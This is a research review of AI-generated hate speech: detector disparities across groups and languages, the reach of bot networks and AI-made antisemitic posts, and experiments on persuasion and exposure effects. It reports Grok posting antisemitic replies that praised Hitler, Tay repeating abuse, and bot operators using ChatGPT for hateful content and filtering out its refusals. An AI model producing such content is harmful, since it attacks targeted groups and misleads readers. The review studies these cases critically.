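Two platforms with the same rules can treat the same post differently if they use different detectors. Fasching and Lelkes built about 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with set phrases, most of them hateful, and ran them through seven detectors. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective to 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service.

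Some of that gap is harmless, because a system with high scores can also use a high threshold. But the systems also differed in which groups they protected. OpenAI's service scored attacks on Christians at 0.81 on average and attacks on "woke people" at 0.42, while Mistral's scored both above 0.94. Mistral's also scored a friendly sentence praising white nationalists above 0.99, apparently because of who it was about, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.02. Either result could be right under some policy, but a platform that buys one of these services also adopts its policy, often without knowing what that policy is.

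A single model's accuracy on the same sentence can also depend on which group the sentence is about. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentences from HateCheck, each in seven versions that differed only in the group, such as women or Muslims. All four language models they tested scored above 95% on HateCheck as a whole. But Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

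The models had to give reasons for their verdicts. In 22 of the 30 sentences that Hy4 missed, it described the version about women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but recognised an attack on a group when the same words were about someone else. Adding a definition of hate speech that names sex as a protected characteristic did not help. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the verdicts did differ. The difference matters particularly for harassment, because abuse sent to a woman is often both aimed at her as an individual and about her sex.

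### Weaker languages

Detectors do worse in many languages than in English, but they do better in some. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found that the best detector for each language averaged 23% precision across five European languages and 9% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Precision was 38% in French and 34% in Spanish, but only 10% in English.

Detectors did better where the targets of hate in their training data resembled those in the tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. Much of the hate in English tweets was about politics, which research collections mostly leave out. The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern, since English has the most. Some samples contained very few hateful tweets (only 31 in Kenya's), so the individual scores are rough.

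The gap between languages can be extreme for single words. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an English insult 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi 0.10. Newer models still have this problem. In the 2026 study of Twitter, GPT-5.1 did particularly badly on non-European languages, as did Perspective. Language models can write fluent abuse in many of these languages, and automatic detectors would probably catch less of a campaign in Arabic or Indonesian than of one in French.

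### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running, but only until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users after February and will not help existing ones move to another service. It says demand for a separate tool has fallen now that AI can do more. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, including comments for the New York Times.

Publishers can replace Perspective with a language model or OpenAI's free moderation service. Researchers have a harder problem, because they need scores that mean the same thing from year to year. Hartmann and colleagues found no available replacement with both a clear definition of what it measures and a fixed version that researchers can cite. Detoxify, the most popular free alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own data and rates swearing as toxic regardless of tone. OpenAI can change the model behind its service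 without changing the name. To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts.

The closure may also stop developers from using Perspective both to filter a model's training text and to grade the finished model, as some did. This was a problem because, if Perspective wrongly treated a dialect as toxic, a model that had never learned the dialect would get a better grade.

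### What a flood of hate would do to moderators

Becker and colleagues' warning that automated campaigns could overwhelm moderation depends partly on how precise the detector is. If the amount of hate grows k-fold and the detector catches the new posts at the same rate as the old ones, the number of flagged posts grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × precision

Ten times as much hate produces only about 46% more flagged posts at the worked example's 5% precision, because nearly all the flagged posts were already false alarms. At Gemini 3.5's precision on Bluesky, the same increase produces about six times as many flagged posts. Moderators using the better detector would start with a much shorter queue, but a surge in hate would lengthen it by a much larger proportion.

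Either way, the number of missed posts grows in proportion to the number of hateful posts. In the example, it would rise from 1,460 to 14,600. To keep it at 1,460, the detector would need a recall of 98.5%, and none of the detectors tested on ordinary posts came near that.

This evidence partly supports the argument that cheap machine-written text lets hate spread at scale. Detectors judge each post by its content and don't need to find copies, so the assumption that a campaign can evade filters by wording every message differently is mostly wrong for openly hateful text. But if a filter catches a fixed share of posts, a large increase in posts still means that more get through. Detection scores understate the problem for harassment, because most detectors process one message at a time, without information about who sent it or how many others the target received that day. A message that mentions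 the target's street may contain nothing for them to flag.

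## How much circulates and how many people see it

Tests of detectors show how much toxic text could get past a filter, but not how much of it people post or whether anyone reads it. The evidence on those questions comes from a few exposed operations and several collections of AI-made posts. The operations mostly used text, while the collections are almost entirely images, video and songs, so a figure for one is weak evidence about the other.

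### Machine-written text in public

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, retrained the open-weight model GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is known for racism and extremism. He called the result GPT-4chan and used bots to post its output on the same board without telling the other users. In one day the bots made about 15,000 posts, about 10% of all posts on the board that day.

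One person with a freely available model could therefore write a noticeable share of the posts on a busy forum. But 4chan is an unusually easy place to do this, because its users are anonymous and need no followers, so a bot's post appears in a thread just like anyone else's. Its readers had also come to a board already full of abuse, so any attention the bots' posts took was mostly from other abusive posts, as we would expect from the attention argument.

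Finding an audience is harder on a platform where accounts need followers. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) describe a network of Twitter bots that they found because its operator was careless. ChatGPT often began a refusal by calling itself "an AI language model", and some bots posted the refusal instead of the text their operator wanted. The researchers searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase and found it in 12,226 of them, from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, which led the researchers to a network of 1,140 accounts.

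The bots revealed themselves in 1,205 of their recent tweets, and 81.3% of these came from requests for harmful, hateful or negative content. Most of these tweets were polite refusals, and requests that succeeded left no such trace. Yang and Menczer point out that the sample overrepresents malicious requests because harmless ones seldom led to refusals. The 81.3% is therefore not an estimate of how much of the network's output was hateful. The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

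The bot network's audience was small. Each bot had 74 followers on average, about 14 of them other bots in the network. The whole network had fewer than 70,000 outside followers, even if no outsider followed more than one bot. The bots could also reach people who did not follow them, because more than a third of their tweets were replies, some to accounts outside the network. Botometer, a detection program, recognised almost none of the bots, because they posted and replied in ways that looked human.

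Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, already had an audience because it answers users publicly on X, which xAI also owns. In July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code and instructions around the model, not the model itself. The company said the change was live for about 16 hours and made Grok pick up the tone and views of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

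Most defences against hate campaigns are designed to stop outsiders who use fake accounts. In this case one company ran the model, the account and the platform, so detecting bots or limiting new accounts would not have stopped the posts. Microsoft's Tay had failed in a similar way nine years earlier, when users taught it to repeat their abuse. xAI explained what caused the posts but not how many people saw them, so the incident is better evidence that such posts can reach a large audience than of how large that audience was.

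Two operations that OpenAI reported in October 2026 had mixed success in finding readers. Iranian operators used invented journalists to get nearly 100 articles published or republished in news outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. This suggests that the place of publication mattered more than the writing, since the same operators were behind both and only the articles had an outlet's readers. A Russian campaign spread some of its claims far enough that officials denied them. Both campaigns were propaganda, so their results don't measure how far hateful text spreads.

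### AI-made antisemitic posts

The most detailed count of AI-made hate is in *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) by CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism on social media and reports posts to the platforms. CyberWell's analysts collected 307 AI-made antisemitic posts published between January 2025 and February 2026. The posts had more than 30 million views and 2.8 million likes, shares and comments.

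TikTok, Instagram and YouTube accounted for 79.2% of the posts. Typical ones were videos of Jews chasing coins, mock film trailers about the Holocaust and songs celebrating attacks on Israel, so most are not examples of machine-written text. A language model may have written some of the lyrics or scripts, but the view counts measure the spread of the finished videos and songs.

The posts averaged almost 99,000 views each, but a few sources received a large share of the views. One Instagram account, which published invented news reports, made 17 of the 307 posts and received 18.6% of the views, or about 330,000 per post. The other posts averaged about 85,000. Instagram as a whole had a quarter of the posts and 62% of the views. The averages are slightly too low because CyberWell had no view counts for still images on Facebook and Instagram.

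People did much of the distribution. One creator made a song celebrating missile strikes on Tel Aviv during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, and other users spread it across all the major platforms. CyberWell reports that this song accounts for a significant share of the 307 posts. A model had to generate the song only once, and users could then copy it for free. Schroeder and colleagues feared a swarm in which each account would write its own version, but copying a single song is still an effective way to reach people.

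The platforms eventually removed 63.5% of the posts, though the share varied widely by platform. The post counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Platform | Posts in the set | Posts removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 115 | 77 | 67.0% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |

The rate for X is based on only 25 posts, so two more removals would have raised it to 28%, the same as YouTube's. CyberWell found a lower overall removal rate, 52.5%, in its annual study of antisemitic posts in 2025. The AI-made posts had a higher rate because a smaller share of them came from X, so the difference doesn't show that platforms deal with AI-made hate better than with other hate. X supplied 8% of the AI-made posts and 37% of the posts in the annual study. If X had supplied 37% of the AI-made posts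 too, and each platform's removal rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 50%.

A removal rate also doesn't show how long posts stayed up before they were removed. Platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that glorified or called for violence against Jews, the highest rate for any kind of content that CyberWell reports. Yet those posts made up a third of the set and received a third of the views, so on average they were seen as often as the rest. Many evidently stayed up long enough to reach an audience. In the formula for harm, p reflects only whether a post survives, even though a post that a platform deletes after a million views has already had most of the effect its author wanted.

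CyberWell's count cannot show what share of antisemitic posts are made with AI, or what share of social media users see them. Estimating a share would require drawing a random sample of all posts and counting how many belong to the category. CyberWell's analysts instead searched for particular keywords, used detection software and reviewed what they found. A longer search could have raised their count without any change in the amount of antisemitism online.

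The method also favors popular posts, which are easier to find, and this raises the average number of views. To decide whether a post was AI-made, the analysts looked for platform labels, watermarks, captions that mentioned AI and visible signs of artificial images. Text usually has none of these, so the analysts would have missed most machine-written abuse on X or in comment sections. CyberWell notes that X's focus on text limited what it found there.

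For the same reason, the finding that 98.4% of the posts date from June 2025 or later is weak evidence of how fast the problem grew. Video generators improved that year, and the war with Iran produced a wave of posts. But many earlier AI-made videos may have gone unrecognised, and older posts have had more time to disappear before anyone finds them.

### The German far right

Some researchers have measured the share of posts with AI-made content by choosing a set of accounts and counting everything they post. In *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, Hiller and Maristany de las Casas (2025) did this for the main accounts of the AfD, the party for which Alternita was later built. Between May and October 2024, AI-made images, video or audio appeared in 23% of the accounts' posts on X, 19% on Instagram and 17% on Facebook.

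Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) gives a much lower figure for the campaign before Germany's February 2025 election. The research group WhoTargetsMe found AI-made media in about 7% of posts from major AfD accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The party may have used AI less during the campaign, or the two counts may have covered different accounts or used different tests for AI. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas looked for deformed hands, garbled lettering and glossy skin, and ran some posts through detection software, but they think they missed some AI content. AI-made media was probably a regular but minor part of what the party published.

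Neither figure measures hate speech. The 23% includes AI-made pictures of smiling blond families as well as ones of threatening migrants. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas also collected 883 AI-made posts by hand from 92 far-right accounts, about 40% of them linked to the AfD, and sorted the posts by message. Anti-migrant messages appeared in 28% of all these posts and 23% of those on X. If the AfD's own AI-made posts on X had the same mix of messages, about one in 20 of all its posts there would have been both AI-made and hostile to migrants. Some of those would be hate speech under the UN's definition, while others would be ordinary arguments about policy.

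The 883 posts got very different amounts of attention. AI-made Instagram posts that showed migrants as criminals averaged more than 5,100 likes, and TikTok posts calling on people to save Germany averaged about 9,500. Most of the AI-generated anti-Muslim music videos got between 10 and 500 likes and shares. Three fake influencers, presented as young women and used to post far-right messages, seldom drew more than 10 comments, and other users often pointed out that they were not real. One of them partnered with a far-right magazine but gained nothing noticeable from it.

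Deutschland Kurier, a newspaper that supports the AfD, published an AI-made image calling for migrants to go home, and Facebook users shared the post 88 times. The same image got 279 shares when an account with 81,000 followers uploaded it. The difference must have come from the audience, the timing or the text around the image.

There is no comparison with posts made without AI. The AfD's accounts already had large followings, and a drawing or stock photograph with the same message might have received just as many likes. The averages therefore show that hostile posts made with AI can be popular, but not that they were popular because of AI.

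Toxic language was rare in the official campaigns that Democracy Reporting International monitored during the 2024 European Parliament election. It appeared in 0.60% of posts, ranging from 0.22% in Sweden to 0.96% in Germany. This count covers text and does not separate machine-written posts from others. It also leaves out subtler hostility of the kind in SoftHateBench, so it probably understates how much of the campaign targeted minorities.

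### Why the machine-written share of toxic text is hard to measure

None of these counts gives the share of toxic text online that language models wrote. In principle, a researcher could take a random sample of toxic posts and run a program that recognises machine-written text. If the program flags a share f of the posts, catches a share r of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, the machine-written share is

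s = (f − e) / (r − e)

An accurate estimate of the machine-written share depends heavily on knowing the program's false positive rate. Suppose models wrote 5% of the posts, and the program catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 22% of the human-written ones. It would flag 25.4% of all posts. A researcher who believed the false positive rate was 20% would calculate a machine-written share of 7.7%, more than one and a half times the true share.

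In practice the errors are much larger. Yang and Menczer tried a program that OpenAI had released for recognising AI text. They averaged its scores over each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated their 1,140 bots from 1,140 human accounts, which gave an F1 score of 0.84. When they applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it labelled 815 of them (41%) as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious.

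Short posts caused many of the errors. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, where the threshold was 52.7. Another program, GPTZero, made the opposite mistake and gave a probability near zero even to tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. Both programs date from 2023. Newer ones may do better, but newer models also write differently, and insults are often as short as these posts, which leaves any program very little text to analyze.

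Searching for refusals that bots posted by accident worked well in 2023, but it can only find careless operators. A simple filter removes the telltale phrases, and a model that never refuses does not produce them, so an absence of such posts today would not show that bots had gone away. The large networks that researchers know about are probably a poor sample of all networks. They could be less successful than the hidden ones, because badly run networks are easier to catch, or more successful, because networks that many people notice are also easier to catch.

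### Whether toxicity draws an audience

Extra toxic posts may increase the total attention that toxic material gets or only divert attention from other toxic posts, depending partly on whether toxicity attracts people. Experiments that hide toxic posts from some users but not others can help test whether it does.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For half of them, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The researchers didn't tell them when this began. The extension used the free detector Detoxify with a low threshold, meant to catch text that three in ten people would call toxic, and hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies.

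Two results suggest that toxic text holds attention. People who saw less toxicity used the platforms less. A combined index of their time, views, clicks and posts fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath, even though they gained nothing by doing so.

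But participants with the filter also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, which more than made up for the time they cut from Facebook. A platform can therefore lose business by removing abuse while the total time people spend on social media hardly changes. This fits the attention argument's assumption of a fixed total better than the fall in Facebook use alone would suggest.

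The average toxicity of what people in the experiment posted themselves also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If that result holds generally, a model's toxic posts could add to the abuse in circulation both directly and by leading people to reply with abuse of their own, which a count of machine-written posts would miss.

Two much larger trials, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, showed none of these effects (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). In the first, from 2022, the filter acted only after someone had reported a comment, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and hid the offensive ones, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Users did not visit the site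 significantly more or less often, or write significantly fewer posts or fewer offensive ones.

The trials were large enough to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, less than half of what the browser experiment found, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. A better explanation is that Nextdoor's filters hid less material. Its second filter hid posts that scored at least 0.70 on Perspective, while the browser extension used a cut-off of 0.3 on a different detector. In the 2022 trial, users without the filter saw about 2.4 reported comments a month out of some 360, or 0.7%. Removing nearly all of them would barely change a person's feed.

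The two studies also looked at different settings. Nextdoor users join with their real names and addresses and talk to people who live nearby, so rude posts there may be about local matters such as parking rather than religion. The volunteers in the browser experiment were heavy users, mostly recruited through advertisements on Twitter. Toxicity seems to hold attention where there is a lot of it and where users already take part in arguments. Neither study tested a tenfold increase in toxicity, and adding abuse may not have the opposite effect of removing it.

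*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment in India on who sees hateful posts. It used a platform similar to TikTok with about 200 million users. For a month, 2 million of them got randomly chosen posts, while 6 million kept the usual ranking system. To capture attacks on India's Muslim minority, Kalra counted political posts that Perspective scored as toxic.

People with the usual feed saw an average of 19 toxic posts a month, out of 247 posts. This is almost 8%, far above the 0.29% of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found hateful, though Kalra used a broader category and counted views instead of posts. Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment saw 38 a month with the usual feed, and those who had seen the fewest saw 10.

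The random feed reduced the average number of toxic posts seen by 27%. People also spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts, so about half of the reduction came from people viewing fewer posts overall. The feed became less toxic mainly for people who had sought out toxic posts. Those who had seen few before saw about three more a month than they otherwise would have.

That last result matters if machine-written posts flood a platform. A personalised feed shows more hate to people who engage with it and less to everyone else. Simon and colleagues expect extra misinformation to be distributed in the same way. If a feed ignored people's tastes and half of all posts were hateful, about half of what everyone saw would be hateful too. Random selection was also a crude way to change a feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content,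 preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a Bluesky study in which feeds designed to vary how extreme the posts were, or to show the newest first, exposed people to less contentious material than feeds ranked by engagement, and people still enjoyed using them.

The users in Kalra's experiment also looked for toxic posts that the random feed didn't show them. They shared 20% fewer toxic posts than the comparison group, but this drop was smaller than the drop in the number they saw, because they shared a larger proportion of those they did see. Kalra estimates from a model fitted to the results that cutting a person's exposure by 1% reduces their sharing of toxic posts by only 0.16%. If the same relation held for increases, which the experiment did not test, doubling the number of toxic posts people saw would raise their sharing by roughly 12%. Users' demand for toxic posts would then limit how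 far a large influx of them could spread through sharing.

### When the readers are machines too

Chirper is a social network on which every user is a language model with a memory and, usually, an assigned personality. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*, studied 7 million text posts by about 32,000 of these agents between April 2023 and May 2024. They found that 31% of the agents had posted something toxic at least once. Because one toxic post was enough to count and the average agent wrote more than 200 posts, this does not mean that nearly a third of the agents were regularly abusive.

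Agents with at least one toxic post got somewhat more likes, views and comments per post than other agents. But 80% of them got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts than on their toxic ones. The other 20% got far more on their toxic posts, and Hashemi and Macy suggest that such agents could become "super-spreaders".

The agents' responses are a poor guide to how people would respond, because reading a post doesn't take up a model's free time as it does a person's. They are more relevant to the worry that swarms of agents could push posts up people's feeds by liking them. On Chirper, agents sometimes liked toxic posts without being told to run a campaign. Whether a human platform would count such likes depends on how well it recognises automated accounts.

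### Posting more and being seen more

According to the attention argument, views per post should fall as the number of posts rises. Democracy Reporting International's studies of election campaigns allow a rough test, because some politicians posted far more than others. In Poland's 2023 parliamentary election, the leaders of the far-right party Confederation posted very often, mostly innocuous material, and got little response. In the 2025 presidential election, the centrist Szymon Hołownia was the most active candidate and had comparatively low engagement per post. Two far-right candidates, Sławomir Mentzen and Karol Nawrocki, got much more engagement per post, largely by criticising opponents and making xenophobic statements.

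Mentzen was one of the Confederation leaders who posted heavily in 2023 with little effect. His later success is consistent with the idea that hostility attracts attention more than volume does, but by then he was also a presidential candidate, so more people were watching him. The comparison counts likes and other reactions, which may not track views. The comparison suggests that generating more posts is unlikely to win an audience by itself, but that a smaller number of hostile posts from a known person can do well.

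Fake accounts can sometimes gain a following by using names and faces that people already know. Across five elections in 2024 and 2025, Democracy Reporting International found 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties, politicians or official bodies, most of them on the far right. Together they had more than 6 million followers, an average of about 8,200 each, compared with 74 for the bots on Twitter. The total counts a person once for every account they follow, and the investigators did not establish that AI had written the posts or that one operator ran the accounts.

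This evidence mostly supports the view that attention limits how far openly toxic text spreads. Models and bots have produced posts in bulk, but the clearest successes relied on an existing forum, a platform's own chatbot, a news outlet or a familiar name. The impersonators on TikTok are a reason for caution, because an agent could set up such accounts more easily than a person. The videos in CyberWell's set also reached large audiences without a known politician behind them, but they aren't text, and the set favours popular posts. The evidence shows very little about harassment, because all of these counts leave out private messages.

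## What machine-written toxic text does to readers and targets

Toxic text can lower readers' opinion of the group it attacks, frighten or silence the person it targets, or encourage violence. All of these effects are part of h, the harm per view in the formula for harm. Researchers have tested machine-written text mainly for its effect on opinions, and nearly all of that text was civil. Most of the evidence on distress and violence comes from hate that people wrote.

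### Civil machine-written text and readers' opinions

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles written by GPT-3 with real propaganda. They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics, some original and some by GPT-3. Participants then rated their agreement with each article's main claim, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. As a baseline, they also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading articles about them.

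| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| All of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best article on each topic from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, 83% of the 23-point effect of the originals. Luck probably raised the figure in the last row, because the researchers picked the best articles by their results in the same survey. A propagandist also would not know in advance which article would do best.

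What each respondent read was chosen at random, so the articles must have caused the change. But probably few respondents had firm views on subjects such as medical supplies in Syria. They also rated each claim soon after reading an article that made it, so the experiment does not show how long their agreement lasted.

DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. At first it copied its stories from other sites, largely the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Around September 20, 2023, its operators began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some published articles still contained parts of the instructions given to the model. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 of the site's articles and found that after the switch to GPT-3, the site published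 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier months before.

They then had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The site's credibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.012 between the two sets. Based on the reported P value of 0.513, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.05 in either direction.

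The site changed its sources when it changed its methods, so the survey compared two ways of running a website rather than human and machine versions of the same story. The site may also have changed in ways that outsiders could not see. In comments reported in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025), Wack cautioned that the results do not apply to campaigns in other contexts. Wack and colleagues also think that most of the articles were there to make the site look like a newspaper. Its operators used it to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought yachts.

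Experiments on ordinary political arguments have had similar results. In three surveys by the sociologist Robb Willer and colleagues, people read messages in favour of policies such as a smoking ban, gun control or a carbon tax (Stanford University, 2025). Messages written by AI and by humans were about equally persuasive, and the effects were strongest among readers who already supported the policy.

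Published experiments use much older models than the ones people use now. Haimerl (2026), writing in July, described a study of 948 British citizens that tested how authentic people found AI imitations of guests on a television debate programme. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Current models may well argue better than those in any of these experiments.

*Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025) reports an experiment on attitudes to people with an opioid addiction, which is closer to the subject of hate. Participants read replies to questions about opioid addiction, written by either GPT-4 or Reddit users. Some read them once, and others every day for 14 days. GPT-4's replies could make attitudes less hostile. A model may not be able to increase stigma as easily, because an insult usually doesn't give readers new information the way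 a helpful answer can.

Models could also persuade readers through repetition. People tend to believe a statement more after seeing it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts, as some did with false claims about the 2020 US election. Because a model can vary the wording, readers may also mistake the posts for independent opinions.

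These experiments apply to hate only by analogy. Most people have no opinion about who funds a border wall until someone asks them, but many have long-held views about Muslims or Jews. A single article is less likely to change those views. The analogy is closest for the polite hostility in SoftHateBench, which resembles the experiments' articles and policy messages.

Ordinary use of language models may make discussion more polite. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative, but toxicity fell by about the distance between a median comment and one at the 20th percentile. Toxicity also fell in comments probably written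 without AI. The researchers interpret this as politeness spreading to other users, though stricter moderation or another change in the forum could also explain it. The study covers ordinary users, not people running hate campaigns.

### Tests with hostile machine-written text

Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, built a copy of a social network where 30 artificial users, run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, debated universal basic income. In one version the artificial users were emotional and confrontational, and in the other they were moderate and admitted doubts. Each of the 122 participants spent ten minutes on one version, without contact with other people.

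Participants noticed the hostility, rating the confrontational debate 3.58 out of 5 for emotionality and the moderate one 2.44. Their opinions on basic income did not change significantly more in the confrontational version, but they wrote fewer comments there, on average 0.28 each compared with 0.77 in the moderate version.

The drop in comments suggests that machine-written hostility can discourage people from speaking even when it does not persuade them. Donkers and Ziegler are cautious about this interpretation because most participants had moderate views and may have felt out of place. The experiment had about 20 people in each of six groups, so it could also have missed a modest change in opinion. The posts attacked opinions about a welfare policy, not the participants or any group they belonged to.

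*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to comparing human and machine authorship. The researchers had GPT-3 write statements about minority groups, many of them hateful but almost all without slurs. Three paid raters scored each of 792 of these statements from 1 to 5 for how harmful it would be if an AI had written it, and again for how harmful it would be if a person had. The two ratings did not differ significantly. For 90.5% of the statements, most of the raters thought a person was the author.

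This is weak evidence that readers react to both in the same way. The same people answered both questions about the same sentence, which encourages consistent answers. They also judged whether the words would harm anyone, rather than reporting how they felt themselves.

Raters outside the targeted group may underestimate the harm. In *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (Ping, Hawdon and Rho, 2024), 458 adults each rated three hateful posts and replied to them. People in the targeted group found posts about race and sexual orientation more hateful than other participants did.

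No published experiment appears to have compared how comparable hateful texts by humans and by models affect people's prejudice or distress. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models as research tools, mentions an experiment by Bär and colleagues with machine-written hate speech, but it was designed to test how offensive people found the messages and how well replies to them worked.

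This gap exists partly because researchers cannot ethically send threats to people who have not agreed to receive them, and many avoid showing participants hateful text at all. Shen and colleagues labelled the HateBench texts themselves partly for that reason. Researchers who do use harmful text get consent, keep the exposure short and explain the deception afterwards. Goldstein and colleagues told their respondents at the end that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false. One ethics board had reviewed the study's risks to respondents, and another had reviewed its risks to society.

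Researchers can also ask participants to act as moderators, as in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, which acknowledges that people may react differently as judges than as targets. These safeguards all make the experience less like harassment, because a participant who has agreed to read abuse knows that the sender has not singled her out, and she can stop at any time.

### What human-written hate does to readers

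One theory is that when people see hate speech often, it shocks them less, they feel less sympathy for its targets, and they become more prejudiced. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, tested this with two national surveys, of 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. According to Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*, Polish adults in the first survey reported how often they came across hate speech against Muslims or gay people, then rated how offensive they found six examples. People who were less sensitive to hate speech tended to be more prejudiced, as the theory predicts.

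The surveys can't show whether prejudice or exposure to hate came first. Prejudiced people may visit places where hate is common and find it less offensive because they agree with it. The experiment avoids this problem, but it had only 76 participants. If the researchers split them into two equal groups, they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.65 standard deviations. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

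Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, surveyed Polish adults twice, six months apart. People who used social media often in the first survey were more prejudiced against Muslims in the second, and more likely to think of anti-Muslim hate speech as normal, than people who got their news from traditional media. Measuring social media use before prejudice strengthens the case that use affects prejudice, but prejudice could still have led people to social media before the first survey. The researchers also didn't measure how much hate speech people saw, only where they got their news.

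*Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* reports a brain-imaging experiment in Poland. After about 15 minutes of hate speech, participants responded less strongly to other people's pain in a brain region involved in understanding what others think and feel. The response was weaker whether the person in pain was Polish or Arab, which suggests that hate speech reduced empathy in general rather than creating new hostility to one group. The experiment measured brain activity in a single session, so it does not show a lasting change in how people treat others.

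*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 55 studies published up to 2021. Each effect is expressed as d, the difference between people with more and less exposure divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.41 means that the average exposed person has more negative attitudes than about 66% of unexposed people.

| Outcome of exposure to hate | d | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Type of study |
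|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes towards the group | 0.41 | 0.01 to 0.82 | 8 | Experiments |
| Negative stereotypes | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.59 | 9 | Experiments |
| Trust between groups | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 | 2 | Experiments |
| Depressive symptoms | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 | 2 | Experiments |
| Life satisfaction | −0.19 | −0.28 to −0.09 | 3 | Correlational |
| Violent behaviour offline | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.61 | 2 | Correlational |

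Exposure to hate speech has a moderate effect on attitudes on average, but the interval runs from almost no effect to a large one. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, which can make a combined estimate too high. A preregistered experiment with 1,285 Austrians, some of whom read hateful comments about Chinese or transgender people, found no effect on its measures. Exposure probably worsens attitudes in some settings, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

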